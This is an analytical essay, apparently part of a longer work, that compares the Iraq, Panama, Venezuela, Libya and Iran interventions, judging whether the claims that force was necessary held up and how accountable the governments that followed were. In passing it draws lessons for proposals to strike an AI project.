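In October 2002 American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. Coalition troops invaded six weeks later. The United States then sent the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people, to find the weapons. The group published its final report in October 2004.

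| Claim before the invasion | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|
| Iraq held at least 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent | Iraq destroyed its hidden stocks in 1991, and only old, leftover shells turned up |
| Iraq made biological weapons in mobile laboratories | The suspect trailers almost certainly made hydrogen for weather balloons |
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme | The programme ended in 1991, and Iraq's ability to restart it then declined |
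| Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for centrifuges | The tubes were most likely for artillery rockets |

The Survey Group also found that Hussein hoped to resume weapons work once sanctions ended. He had let others believe he still had weapons, partly to deter Iran. The necessity claim was still false, because the coalition went to war over weapons it said Iraq already had.

The American and British governments were wrong even though they held almost all the secret evidence. Much of the story about mobile laboratories came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted he had lied. Centrifuge experts at the American Department of Energy had doubted the claim about the tubes, and the State Department's intelligence branch had disagreed with the judgement on the nuclear programme. Most voters could not weigh these disagreements because the full estimate was classified,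 so they had to trust officials who had seen it and who mostly spoke as if the matter were settled.

People outside those governments did have one check, the inspectors who returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. The invasion began thirteen days later. The inspectors had asked for more time, and the coalition would have lost little by waiting, because Iraq showed no sign that it was about to attack.

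The failure in Iraq shows that an intervener's confidence and better access to evidence are not enough for outsiders to accept its claim that force is necessary, and an AI project would probably be even harder for them to inspect. The failure does not prove that secret evidence is usually wrong. Intelligence agencies had underestimated Iraq's weapons programs before 1991, and the French and German services also suspected in 2002 that Iraq was hiding something. The Survey Group is an encouraging example because the government that had made the error paid for the investigation and published its findings a month before a presidential election, although voters still re-elected George W. Bush.

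### Fourteen months of foreign rule

Hussein's government fell in April 2003. The United States first sent a retired general, Jay Garner, who planned to remove only the most senior members of Hussein's Baath Party and to use Iraqi soldiers for reconstruction. In May the diplomat Paul Bremer replaced him, became head of the new occupation government, the Coalition Provisional Authority, and reversed both plans within two weeks.

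Bremer's first order, of 16 May, dissolved the Baath Party and barred members of its four highest ranks from public employment. It also removed all full party members from the top three layers of management in ministries, hospitals and universities. Estimates of how many people lost their jobs range from about 20,000 to 100,000, and many of them were teachers. Japan's occupiers had removed far fewer civil servants. Bremer later handed control of the policy to Iraqi politicians, several of them former exiles, who applied it more harshly and sometimes used it to bar rivals from elections.

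A week later Bremer dissolved the armed forces. Jan (2026), in *How the Iran War is related to the real winner of the Iraq War*, writes that some 400,000 soldiers went home with their weapons and without pay, and that the order gave the insurgency its recruits. Downes describes the same mechanism for defeated armies in general. Bremer's defenders say that the army had already disbanded itself, that looters had stripped its barracks, and that recalling officers who had massacred Kurds and Shia would have turned most of the population against the occupation. No intact army remained to preserve, but the coalition could have called soldiers back to be paid and vetted. It began paying most of them only in July, after angry demonstrations.

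Although the Bush administration spoke of spreading democracy, Bremer put off elections. In June 2003 he cancelled a local vote in Najaf, and in July he appointed a Governing Council of 25 Iraqis. He wanted a constitution written before Iraqis chose a government. Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, the most influential Shia cleric in Iraq, objected that only elected Iraqis could write one. When Bremer proposed regional meetings of selected notables instead of a national vote, tens of thousands of Sistani's followers marched in January 2004. The United States then accepted a timetable for elections. Unlike in Japan, where the occupiers drafted the constitution themselves, the push for an elected assembly in Iraq came from a cleric whom the occupiers could not safely defy.

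On 28 June 2004 Bremer transferred sovereignty to an interim government under Ayad Allawi, a former exile with ties to the CIA. About 138,000 American troops stayed. The day before the transfer, Bremer had renewed an order that protected coalition soldiers and foreign contractors from Iraqi courts.

### Elections and civil war

Iraqis elected a transitional assembly on 30 January 2005. About 58% of registered voters took part, but in Anbar, a mainly Sunni province, only 2% did, because Sunni parties boycotted the vote and insurgents threatened to kill voters. As a result, the assembly had very few Sunni Arab members when it wrote the constitution. In the October referendum, 79% of voters approved the constitution. More than two-thirds of voters in two Sunni provinces rejected it, and the same result in a third province would have defeated it. Sunnis took part in the parliamentary election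 that December, but most people voted for parties of their own sect or ethnic group.

The elections did not stop the violence. In February 2006 bombers destroyed the dome of a Shia shrine in Samarra, and Sunni insurgents and Shia militias, some of them operating inside the police, began killing civilians in large numbers. Iraq Body Count, a project that tallies reported deaths, recorded more than 29,000 violent civilian deaths that year and has counted about 200,000 since 2003. Surveys that also try to capture unreported deaths give higher totals. According to Jan, 4,488 Americans died and the war cost the United States $2 trillion.

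Violence fell after 2007, when the United States sent more troops and paid Sunni tribes to fight al-Qaeda. American forces left in December 2011. In June 2014 the Islamic State, a jihadist group whose commanders included former officers of Hussein's army, captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city. Iraqi forces took three years to recapture it and relied on American air power and Iranian-backed militias. Those militias became an official part of the armed forces in 2016, though several still take direction from Iran.

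### Who can remove an Iraqi government?

Between 2005 and 2022 the premiership changed hands six times without a coup. This was a real change in a country where rulers had taken power by coup and Hussein had ruled for 24 years. But voters often had little influence on who took over. In 2010 Allawi's alliance won 91 seats and Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki's won 89. The Federal Supreme Court ruled that parties could form the largest bloc after the election, and Maliki kept his job after nine months of bargaining. He left in 2014 only after Mosul had fallen and Iran, the United States and his own allies had turned against him.

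In October 2019 young Iraqis, most of them Shia, began protesting against corruption and Iranian influence. Security forces and militias killed about 600 people over the following months. Prime Minister Adil Abdul-Mahdi resigned in November after Sistani called on parliament to reconsider its support for him, and his successor held an early election in 2021. The cleric Moqtada al-Sadr's movement won the most seats, 73 of 329, but his Shia rivals blocked him from forming a government. Sadr's legislators resigned, and fighting between his supporters and rival militias killed about 30 people in Baghdad in August 2022. The parties that Sadr had beaten then made Mohammed Shia al-Sudani prime minister. Sudani's coalition won the most seats, 46, in the November 2025 election.

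Jan calls Iraq an authoritarian state under parties with deep ties to Iran. The standard ratings only partly support this, and they differ from one another. Polity gave Iraq −9 in Hussein's last years, coded it as under foreign occupation from 2003 to 2009, and raised it to +6, the usual threshold for democracy, in 2014. Iraq still had that score when the series ended in 2018. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, has recently given Iraq about 30 points out of 100 and calls it "not free". V-Dem classes it as an electoral autocracy, meaning that it holds multiparty elections without enough freedom to make them fair.

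Polity's score depends mainly on formal institutions. The lower ratings also reflect murdered journalists, militias that police are afraid to arrest, and courts that yield to powerful parties. These problems matter a great deal for accountable government because Iraqis can help vote out a minister but have almost no remedy against an armed group that keeps its weapons whoever wins. Iraqis have more control over their rulers than under Hussein, but much less than Germans or Japanese had twenty years after their defeat.

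Since the weapons did not exist, the invasion could prevent almost none of the harm that the coalition had named. The left side of the decision rule was therefore close to zero, which reduces the rule to (q0 − q1)G > C. The improvement in government alone had to outweigh the direct losses from the war. Some Kurds and Shia who had lost relatives to Hussein's massacres think it did. But C includes the damage from a civil war and the rise of the Islamic State, and that is hard to justify for a government only partly accountable to its people, even if G is large.

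Iraqis also had little power over the foreigners who had overthrown Hussein. In September 2007 guards from Blackwater, an American security company, shot dead 17 civilians in a Baghdad square. Iraqi courts could not try them. An American jury convicted four of the guards in 2014, and President Donald Trump pardoned them in 2020. Congress left its 2002 authorisation for the war in force until December 2025, long after Hussein's fall. Trump's administration cited it as legal grounds for the American drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad in January 2020.

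## Panama 1989 and Venezuela 2026: seizing an indicted ruler

In Panama and Venezuela the United States seized the ruler and let local politicians govern from the start, whereas in Iraq American officials governed for fourteen months before handing power to Iraqis. Manuel Noriega of Panama surrendered to American forces on 3 January 1990, and American forces captured Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela on 3 January 2026. Both men faced American drug charges and had stayed in power after an election that their side had apparently lost. The apparent winner of Panama's election became president at once, but in Venezuela Maduro's vice-president took over, and eleven months later the country had no election date.

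### Noriega and the annulled election

Noriega commanded the Panama Defense Forces, which combined the army and the police, and from 1983 he decided who could be president. The CIA had paid him for information for years. In February 1988 two federal grand juries in Florida indicted him for helping Colombian traffickers move cocaine to the United States. Panama's president tried to dismiss him that month, but Noriega's allies in the legislature removed the president instead. American sanctions then damaged the economy but did not force Noriega out.

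Panamanians voted on 7 May 1989. A count organised by the Catholic Church showed the opposition candidate, the lawyer Guillermo Endara, beating Noriega's candidate by about three to one. Former US president Jimmy Carter, an election observer, publicly accused the government of fraud. On 10 May the electoral tribunal annulled the election, and Noriega's supporters beat Endara and one of his running mates in the street.

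On 15 December the legislature made Noriega head of government and declared that a state of war existed with the United States. The next day Panamanian soldiers shot dead an American marine officer near a roadblock. President George H. W. Bush ordered an invasion, which began on 20 December with about 26,000 troops, roughly half of them already stationed at American bases along the Panama Canal. Bush said he was protecting American lives, defending democracy, fighting drug trafficking and upholding the canal treaties.

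A Miami jury convicted Noriega in 1992, so the criminal charges were well founded. But removing him did not end drug trafficking through Panama. In 1991 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported that it might have doubled since the invasion.

### Endara and his successors

Endara took the oath of office at an American base as the invasion began. A week later the electoral tribunal withdrew its annulment of the election and confirmed his victory. Panamanians had elected him, though he needed foreign soldiers to take office. The UN General Assembly still condemned the invasion by 75 votes to 20.

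In February 1990 Endara replaced the Defense Forces with a police force under civilian control. Many of the same men served in it, and when a former police chief led a revolt that December, American troops put it down. In 1994 the legislature amended the constitution to ban a standing army. These changes left the officers, who had chosen Panama's rulers since a coup in 1968, without an army to keep doing so.

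The number of Panamanians who died in the invasion is disputed. The American military counted 202 civilians and 314 soldiers, and later accepted that its figure for soldiers was too high. Human rights organisations estimated about 300 civilian deaths, while some Panamanian groups spoke of thousands. Fire destroyed much of El Chorrillo, a poor neighbourhood beside Noriega's headquarters, and left at least 15,000 people homeless. Twenty-three American soldiers also died. In 2018 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights found the United States responsible for violating the victims' rights and recommended compensation, but it had no power to enforce the recommendation.

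Panamanians did gain control over their rulers. In 1994 they elected Ernesto Pérez Balladares, whose party had supported Noriega, and Endara handed over the presidency. In 1998 Pérez Balladares asked voters to let him run again, and they refused. The governing party lost all seven presidential elections from 1994 to 2024 and gave up office each time. Corruption remained serious, but in 2023 a court convicted former president Ricardo Martinelli of money laundering. Outside the countries that the Allies freed or occupied in 1945, Panama provides some of the best evidence for the aftermath claim.

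### The capture of Maduro

Maduro had governed Venezuela since 2013. International observers considered his re-elections in 2018 and 2024 fraudulent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Venezuela's Post-Maduro Political Transition and U.S. Policy* (2026). The authorities barred the opposition leader, María Corina Machado, from standing in 2024, so she supported a retired diplomat, Edmundo González Urrutia. The electoral council declared Maduro the winner but never published the tally sheets, and the available evidence suggests that González won. UN investigators have documented torture and killings by Maduro's security forces.

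The United States justified the operation mainly by citing the drug trade, not the stolen election. The Justice Department had charged Maduro with narco-terrorism in 2020, and a new indictment in 2026 accused him of working with Tren de Aragua, a gang that began in Venezuela's prisons. Trump also claimed that Venezuela had stolen oil from the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Capture of Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro* noted in January that experts disputed both this claim and the claim that Maduro directed the gang. Maduro is in an American jail awaiting trial, so a court can test the charges against him, whereas Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, could no longer be tried after he was killed later in 2026.

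The attack on Caracas began at about 1:50 in the morning, and the American force left with Maduro and his wife the same night. Venezuela's interior minister said about 100 people had died. On 5 January Delcy Rodríguez, the vice-president and oil minister, became acting president on the orders of the supreme court, according to Caracol Radio's *¿Qué se sabe de las elecciones presidenciales en Venezuela?* (2026).

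Trump chose to work with Rodríguez. The State Department had called González the rightful president a year earlier, but Trump now said Machado "doesn't have the respect", CBS News reported. Machado suggested that he might fear armed groups would resist a transition, but argued that most soldiers and police supported one. Trump also reportedly warned Rodríguez that she would fare worse than Maduro if she did not cooperate.

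On 7 January Secretary of State Marco Rubio set out a three-phase plan: stabilisation, then economic recovery and political reconciliation, then a transition to democracy. Venezuelans would be able to replace Rodríguez only in the last phase.

The argument for putting stability first was serious. Iraq had shown the danger of dismissing the people who ran the army and the ministries, and many observers had predicted chaos if Maduro was removed by force. The Congressional Research Service found in August that this chaos had not occurred. Keeping Venezuela's military and civilian officials may have saved many lives, but it also left in office people who had helped Maduro stay in power.

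### Oil money and sanctions

Under a deal with Rodríguez's government, American officials work with trading companies to sell Venezuela's oil exports, pay the revenue into accounts that the United States controls, and release money to her government. Neither government has published the details of the deal. Trump reportedly said in July that the United States had collected more than $13 billion. That is about 12% of Venezuela's 2025 GDP, as estimated by the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

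This is a new power for the intervener, with little supervision. Venezuelan voters have no say over the accounts. A State Department official said in April that the accounting firm KPMG would audit the process every quarter, but in July another official told Congress that KPMG was "monitoring" the payments and did not mention a formal audit. The House of Representatives has passed a spending bill whose accompanying report would require the State Department to account for the money, but the bill had not become law by August.

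Sanctions give the United States a second form of control. It has kept its 2019 sanctions on the state oil company and issues licences for the business it wants to allow. In April it lifted its personal sanctions on Rodríguez, and it has reportedly told federal prosecutors not to act against her. She had not publicly committed to an election timetable in return. The European Union and Canada kept their sanctions on her.

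Rodríguez has given Washington much of what it wanted. Her government opened the oil and mining industries to foreign investors, reduced ties with Cuba and Iran, and extradited a businessman accused of laundering money for Maduro. In June it supported an American strike that killed the leader of Tren de Aragua. Oil exports to the United States reached 786,000 barrels a day in July, the most since 2019. This roughly fits the theory of compliant rulers, since Rodríguez can make such concessions without facing voters.

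Her alignment with Trump has also divided the ruling party, the United Socialist Party of Venezuela. In a speech on 29 October, reported by the Uruguayan newspaper la diaria, she acknowledged that some people thought she was giving up too much and others thought she was moving too slowly, but she insisted that Venezuela made its own decisions. Two days earlier, Trump had joked that Venezuela should become the 51st state and elect a governor instead of a president.

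### Prisoners and police

An amnesty law helped free more than 800 political prisoners between January and May, though many remain under surveillance or other restrictions. The law excluded many military officers, as well as Machado and other exiled politicians. Foro Penal, a Venezuelan human rights group, counted 382 political prisoners at the start of August. Its count had fallen to 319 by 16 November, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Talks Extended to Close Monday* (2026), an article produced by an automated newsroom. Machado puts the number above 400. Caraota Digital's *Tenemos que hacer justicia verdadera* (2026) reported that on 4 December Rodríguez promised pardons before the end of the year but had not yet decided who would qualify.

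The people who ran the repression have mostly kept their power. Diosdado Cabello, the interior minister, faces American drug charges much like Maduro's and arguably controls the armed civilian groups known as *colectivos*. Rodríguez replaced the defence minister with a former head of military intelligence whom human rights investigators accuse of grave abuses. In March the UN human rights office found that "structures that have sustained persecution for years have not been dismantled". Laws that restrict the press and independent organisations were still in force in August.

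Two earthquakes on 24 June killed more than 6,100 people and delayed negotiations. The United States sent about 2,000 military personnel to help and committed $386 million in aid. The disaster gave Rodríguez a reason to put reconstruction first, but her government's response angered people who thought it was too slow. AtlasIntel surveys found that 45.7% of Venezuelans considered an election more urgent after the earthquakes, while 32% thought it less important than rebuilding.

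### The talks and the missing date

Formal talks began in Caracas on 6 August. Jorge Rodríguez, the acting president's brother and head of the National Assembly, leads the government side. Dinorah Figuera leads the other delegation, which represents the assembly elected in 2015. The United States supports the talks, but Machado, the most prominent opposition leader, has no seat in them.

For months American officials showed little interest in having her back. At a Senate hearing in July, senators asked a State Department official about claims that the United States had stopped her from returning, and he answered that further reforms had to come first. She returned without warning on 25 October. The next day Rubio said that everybody should be committed to the transition, according to a later edition of Seelke's *Venezuela's Post-Maduro Political Transition And U.S. Policy*.

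The Rio Times' *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026) reports that an American official also set out an order of steps on 26 October. Venezuela would renew its supreme court by the end of 2026 and its electoral council soon afterwards. Rodríguez would then declare the presidency vacant, which would open a six-month period for calling an election. Machado gives a similar account of Rubio's plan in Ámbito's *María Corina Machado anticipó que Venezuela podría celebrar elecciones presidenciales en 2027* (2026). The six months would begin only when Rodríguez declared the vacancy, so a delay in any earlier step would keep her in office longer. The constitution's 180-day limit for an acting president had already run out in July.

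Negotiators have agreed on a process to renew the court and have started consultations on several laws, including ones on political parties and hate speech. A fourth round ended on 23 November without an electoral timetable, and negotiators expected to meet again on 10 December. On 26 November, Jorge Rodríguez said that the two sides had not discussed electoral laws, according to Infobae's *Jefe negociador del chavismo niega que se haya hablado sobre leyes electorales* (2026). Ruling-party loyalists still ran the electoral council, and its renewal had to wait for the new law on parties. Machado still could not stand for president because the comptroller general had not lifted the ban on her holding office.

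In early December 2026, Venezuela had no election date. In 2001online's *María Corina Machado pone fecha a las Presidenciales*, Machado proposed 24 July 2027, once the country had a new court and electoral council. ABC Color's *Machado agradece a senador de EEUU Bernie Moreno por pedir comicios* (2026) reported that on 1 December Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator who praises the capture of Maduro, also called for a vote in July. He complained that the talks had not set a timetable for appointing the court and council. Seelke reports that American officials have suggested late 2027 or early 2028. Delcy Rodríguez has promised elections but calls it irresponsible to hold them before the country has rebuilt. On 3 December her brother said that the government would recognise the result of any constitutional election, in 2001online's *Jorge Rodríguez sobre futuros comicios en Venezuela*, but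 he gave no date either.

González returned that evening after more than two years in Spain. Perfil's *Edmundo González Urrutia volvió a Venezuela después del exilio* noted that the authorities let him in although they had not announced withdrawing his arrest warrant.

### Transition or remnant?

The State Department and the Rodríguez siblings say that an orderly transition is under way. In a statement quoted in NTN24's *Edmundo González volvió a casa tras dos años en el exilio* (2026), the department credited the talks with the release of hundreds of prisoners and the return of hundreds of opposition figures. Figuera broadly agrees and argues that Venezuela must build a fair system before an election date can mean much. This argument has some merit, since an early vote run by the old electoral council might repeat the fraud of 2024. Machado also wants a new council before a vote.

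Other observers see a remnant of the old regime that survives by pleasing Washington. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service call the process "normalization without transition", and some expect Rodríguez to delay an election until foreign governments press her harder. Moreno accuses the government of protecting its power and privileges while telling voters to wait. Machado's view is between the two. She calls the transition irreversible and thanks Trump for making it possible, but says the repressive system remains and everybody in the country is under surveillance, as La Estrella de Panamá's *María Corina Machado denuncia vigilancia en Venezuela y plantea elecciones* (2026) reported.

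Much of the evidence so far fits both views. A government that only wanted to satisfy Washington would also free prisoners, admit exiles and promise to respect election results, because it could do all of this without losing power. Stronger evidence of a transition would be a supreme court that rules against the government, an end to the ban on Machado, or a declaration that the presidency is vacant. The court comes first, with appointments due by December. If the government appointed loyal judges, it would meet the deadline but make a fair election less likely.

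Rodríguez also has personal reasons to delay. She had reportedly been a priority target for American drug investigators, and her protection from prosecution depends on the U.S. administration finding her useful. Out of office, she would be less useful and might also face charges in Venezuela. A credible promise of safety could make her more willing to leave, but it would deny her government's victims a chance of justice.

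Even an opposition victory would not settle who commanded the security forces. If Cabello or officers like him still controlled armed men after the vote, the new president might hold office only as long as they allowed it, as the winner of Cambodia's 1993 election did.

How the United States responds if Rodríguez misses a deadline will also show its aims. Rubio said in October that the United States could use sanctions to make her government keep its commitments. Withdrawing oil licences would pressure her but also hurt American companies. If Washington let deadlines pass while new oil contracts went ahead, that would suggest it valued a compliant government more than an elected one.

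### What differs from Panama

The clearest difference is who took office. Endara had won an election seven months earlier, and Panama's own electoral tribunal soon confirmed his victory. Rodríguez has never won a presidential election. González had a claim much like Endara's, but Trump passed over him, so Venezuelans must now negotiate for a new election with the party that apparently lost the last one.

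Installing González would have been harder than installing Endara. In Panama, American troops also defeated the Defense Forces, which had kept Noriega in power, and stayed to protect Endara, so he could dissolve them. The raid on Caracas left Venezuela's army, police and militias intact, so González would have needed officers who had served Maduro to obey him. Machado believes that most would have, but nobody can be sure, because the United States did not try to install him.

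The Panamanian method would have required far more soldiers in Venezuela. Panama had about 2.4 million people in 1989, and the invasion force had one soldier for every 92 of them. Venezuela has about 26.9 million people, so the same ratio would require some 290,000 soldiers. Criminal gangs and Colombian guerrillas also hold large parts of the country. No American president was likely to send that many soldiers, although a smaller force might have been enough to protect an elected government in Caracas.

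The United States also has more money at stake in Venezuela than it had in Panama. An elected government might publish and renegotiate the oil deal, which gives Washington a reason to prefer the current government. But commercial interests can also favour reform. Some oil companies have held back from large investments because they doubt Venezuela's laws and stability, and independent courts might reassure them.

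Treaties signed with Panama in 1977 required the United States to hand over the canal and withdraw its troops by the end of 1999, and it did both on time. The terms of the Venezuelan oil deal are secret, so Venezuelans cannot tell whether or when the United States must give up control of the money.

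## Libya 2011 and Iran 2026: air war without occupation

In 2011 NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and the rebels then killed him. In 2026 American and Israeli strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. No foreign army occupied either country afterwards. Armed groups divided control of Libya, while Iran's regime survived and its generals gained power. Most proposals to strike an AI project also involve attacking from a distance and leaving no soldiers behind to govern.

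### From protecting Benghazi to removing Gaddafi

Gaddafi had ruled Libya since 1969. When protests began in Benghazi in February 2011, his forces killed hundreds of people, and army units in the east soon changed sides. The rebels set up a National Transitional Council. By mid-March Gaddafi's troops had retaken several towns and were approaching Benghazi. On 17 March he said on the radio that his troops would show no mercy to fighters who resisted but would spare those who laid down their weapons.

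On 17 March 2011, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Russia, China and three other members abstaining. It allowed states to use "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out a foreign occupation force. French aircraft attacked Gaddafi's forces outside Benghazi two days later.

The aim soon widened. In April the American, British and French leaders wrote in a joint article that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. The rebels had just rejected an African Union ceasefire plan because it did not require him to leave. NATO kept bombing after the danger to Benghazi had passed, France dropped weapons to rebels in the western mountains, and Qatar sent soldiers to help them. Tripoli fell in August. On 20 October NATO aircraft hit a convoy leaving the city of Sirte,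 and rebel fighters caught and killed Gaddafi.

Supporters of overthrowing Gaddafi argued that civilians could not be safe while he commanded an army, since any ceasefire would have depended on his word. Their fear was reasonable, because his forces shelled the besieged city of Misrata for weeks. But the Security Council had not voted to overthrow him, and Russia cited Libya in October 2011 when it and China vetoed a resolution on Syria.

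### Was a massacre imminent?

In 2016 the British House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee reported on the intervention and concluded that the available evidence did not support the claim that Gaddafi would have ordered a massacre of civilians in Benghazi. His troops had recently retaken other towns without attacking civilians. The committee found that the British government had taken his threats at face value without properly analysing the rebellion, and that a limited operation to protect civilians had drifted into regime change.

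The political scientist Alan Kuperman had made a similar case in 2013. He noted that only about 3% of the people recorded as wounded in Misrata in the first weeks of fighting were women or children, which suggests that Gaddafi's forces were not firing at random. He estimated that NATO's intervention made the war about six times as long, and its death toll at least seven times as high, as if the government had won quickly.

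That estimate assumes that the killing would have stopped once Gaddafi won. His guards had killed about 1,200 inmates at Abu Salim prison in 1996, and he might have treated captured rebels the same way. Most of the victims would have been men, so the figures from Misrata don't rule this out. The committee showed that the British government lacked good evidence of a coming massacre, but nobody can prove that one would not have happened.

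Defenders of the intervention also compare Libya with Syria, where Western governments did not bomb Bashar al-Assad's forces to protect the 2011 uprising, and hundreds of thousands of people died. Libya's later wars killed far fewer. The comparison supports the intervention only if Libya would have had a long civil war like Syria's without it. In March 2011 Gaddafi seemed close to winning, so a quick victory followed by harsh repression was at least as likely. Even after such a victory, armed rebels might have fought on for years.

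President Barack Obama said in 2016 that his worst mistake was probably failing to plan for the aftermath in Libya, but that intervening there had been right. He therefore still accepted the necessity claim after giving up the aftermath claim.

### Elections and militias

Libya made a promising start. In July 2012 about 62% of registered voters took part in its first free national election in decades, and the Transitional Council handed power to the new congress a month later. But the men who had fought Gaddafi belonged to hundreds of local brigades, and the new government had no army strong enough to disarm them. It paid the fighters instead, which gave more men a reason to join the brigades.

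The brigades then used their weapons to influence politics. In spring 2013 gunmen surrounded ministries until the congress passed a law banning many former officials from office. That October militiamen briefly kidnapped the prime minister. Islamist parties did badly in the June 2014 parliamentary election, and an alliance of militias that included their supporters seized Tripoli. The new parliament met in Tobruk, in the east, and the old congress reconvened in Tripoli.

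Khalifa Haftar, a former general who controlled much of the east, attacked Tripoli in 2019 with help from Russian mercenaries and the United Arab Emirates. Turkey sent forces to defend the city, and the two sides agreed to a ceasefire in 2020. The authorities postponed a presidential election due in December 2021 and never held it. In 2025 rival governments still ruled the east and west, and Libyans had not elected a national parliament since 2014.

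A foreign stabilisation force might have protected the congress from the gunmen, but neither Western governments nor the Transitional Council wanted one. Iraq shows that foreign troops would not have guaranteed a better result, but without them the winners of the 2012 election had little control over the country's armed groups.

The war also weakened a check on American presidents. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president must end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them. Obama's lawyers argued that the bombing of Libya did not count as "hostilities", partly because Libyan forces could hardly harm Americans. In June 2011 the House of Representatives refused to authorise the operation but also rejected a bill to restrict its funding, so the bombing continued. If later presidents accept this argument, the law will restrain them least when American forces face little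 danger.

Gaddafi had given up his nuclear weapons programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. In a speech two days after the bombing of Libya began, Khamenei mocked him for handing over his nuclear equipment and said Iran had been right not to do the same.

### Two wars against Iran

By 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60% purity, not far below the roughly 90% used in weapons. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and killing its commanders and scientists on 13 June 2025. The United States joined on 22 June, and the fighting stopped two days later.

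Protests over the cost of living began that December and grew into a nationwide movement against the regime. Security forces crushed it in January 2026. The authorities acknowledged more than 3,000 deaths, according to Newsbomb's *Συνεχίζονται αμείωτα οι εκτελέσεις διαδηλωτών στο Ιράν*. Prieur (2026) puts the toll at 6,000 or more in *Regime Change in Iran, Underpants Gnomes, and the Phase II Problem*, and Ynet's *Trump promised ‘regime change’* (2026) refers to tens of thousands of deaths.

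On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Khamenei and many of his senior advisers. President Trump told Iranians to take over their government once the bombing was finished. On 1 April he said regime change had never been the goal but had happened because the original leaders were all dead. Prieur, a former American official, objects that a regime is a set of rules about who may hold power, and these rules survived.

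RUSI's *Four Alternative End States in Iran* describes the objective as ending the missile and nuclear programmes, with American influence over Iranian oil as a likely unstated benefit. Ewers and Tabatabai (2026), in *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy*, write that the objectives changed from week to week. This makes it harder for voters to hold a president to account, since he can always judge the war by whichever aim has gone best. The war's direct harm is easier to identify, and includes the bombing of an elementary school, which killed 170 people, mostly children.

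Iran fired missiles or drones at all six Gulf Arab states on the first day and later hit civilian infrastructure, including data centres. It also restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Pakistan mediated a ceasefire in April. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Ceasefire extension is not in the cards for US-Iran talks, official says*, a memorandum signed in June gave the United States and Iran 60 days, with a possible extension, to agree on limits to Iran's nuclear programme and relief from sanctions. The memorandum soon broke down over the strait. By 21 July, Iranian authorities were reporting American attacks on 95 places in ten days, according to Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026).

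### Who governs Iran now

On 8 March the Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that chooses the supreme leader, elected Khamenei's son Mojtaba. RUSI reports that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the regime's main military force, had decisive influence over the choice because the clerics relied on it for protection. Mojtaba has not been seen in public since. Gulf News' *Unseen for nine months* reported in December that the authorities had released no new photograph or recording of him, although a clerical society in Qom had just raised his religious rank.

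Officials say Mojtaba Khamenei is healthy and in charge. They publish written orders in his name, and the constitution requires his approval for decisions of the Supreme National Security Council (Outlook India, *Who Runs Iran As Mojtaba Khamenei Continues To Rule From The Shadows?*). President Masoud Pezeshkian has been less consistent. He said in July that contact with Mojtaba was increasing, in August that it was very difficult, and in September that they had met twice, once for more than seven hours (ABP Live, *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?*, 2026).

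An article in Hindustan Times reports that six members of the security council now make the main decisions together. Pezeshkian has confirmed in an interview that a group of six exists. The others are believed to be:

- Ahmad Vahidi, commander of the Revolutionary Guards
- Mohsen Rezaei, the council's secretary and a former Guards commander
- Mohammad Bagher Qalibaf, speaker of parliament and a former Guards general
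- Ali Abdollahi, chief of the armed forces' general staff
- Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister

Khamenei settled disputes himself, whereas these six have to agree on the largest questions, such as war and nuclear policy. But they share power only with one another. Pezeshkian and Qalibaf hold elected offices, but an unelected council screens the candidates, and voters cannot remove the generals. Gulf News reports that Rezaei recently appointed conservatives to oversee energy, infrastructure and food security. This may reduce Pezeshkian's control over his government.

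Social rules have loosened. Some officials' daughters go out with their hair uncovered, a few expensive restaurants in Tehran serve wine, and a pop star convicted over his use of Koranic verses has come home. These changes matter to the people who enjoy them, but the generals give up little by allowing them, and Iranians would have no independent court to turn to if the generals reversed them.

Political repression has continued in Iran. Hossein Taeb, a cleric who helped suppress protests in 2009, largely controls domestic security. Since August he has commanded the Basij, a paramilitary force recruited through mosques. The force has held nightly rallies in public squares and given rifles to loyalists. The human rights group Hengaw recorded at least 124 arrests in October, according to Bianet's *Hengaw* (2026).

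Most of the executions recorded in Iran in 2026 were for murder or drug offences, though Hindustan Times presents the total of nearly 700 as part of an effort to frighten protesters. HeadTopics' *گزارش سازمان حقوق بشر ایران* (2026), which summarises figures from the group Iran Human Rights, lists 691 executions by the end of October, including 353 for murder, 244 for drug offences and 81 on political charges. The group helped to count at least 1,639 executions in 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *إيران تعدم 3 أشخاص على خلفية احتجاجات يناير*, so the monthly rate has roughly halved.

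Political executions, by contrast, have risen. A later HeadTopics summary reports that the authorities executed 74 protesters and political prisoners between 18 March and 16 November, which Iran Human Rights calls the most in so short a period since the 1980s. Courts had sentenced at least 121 people to death over the January protests.

### The missing uranium

The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants and ended most international inspection. In November 2026, The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported that the IAEA had inspected Iranian sites almost daily before the strikes, but had since been unable to verify what happened to 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. By the agency's usual measure, this is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriches it further.

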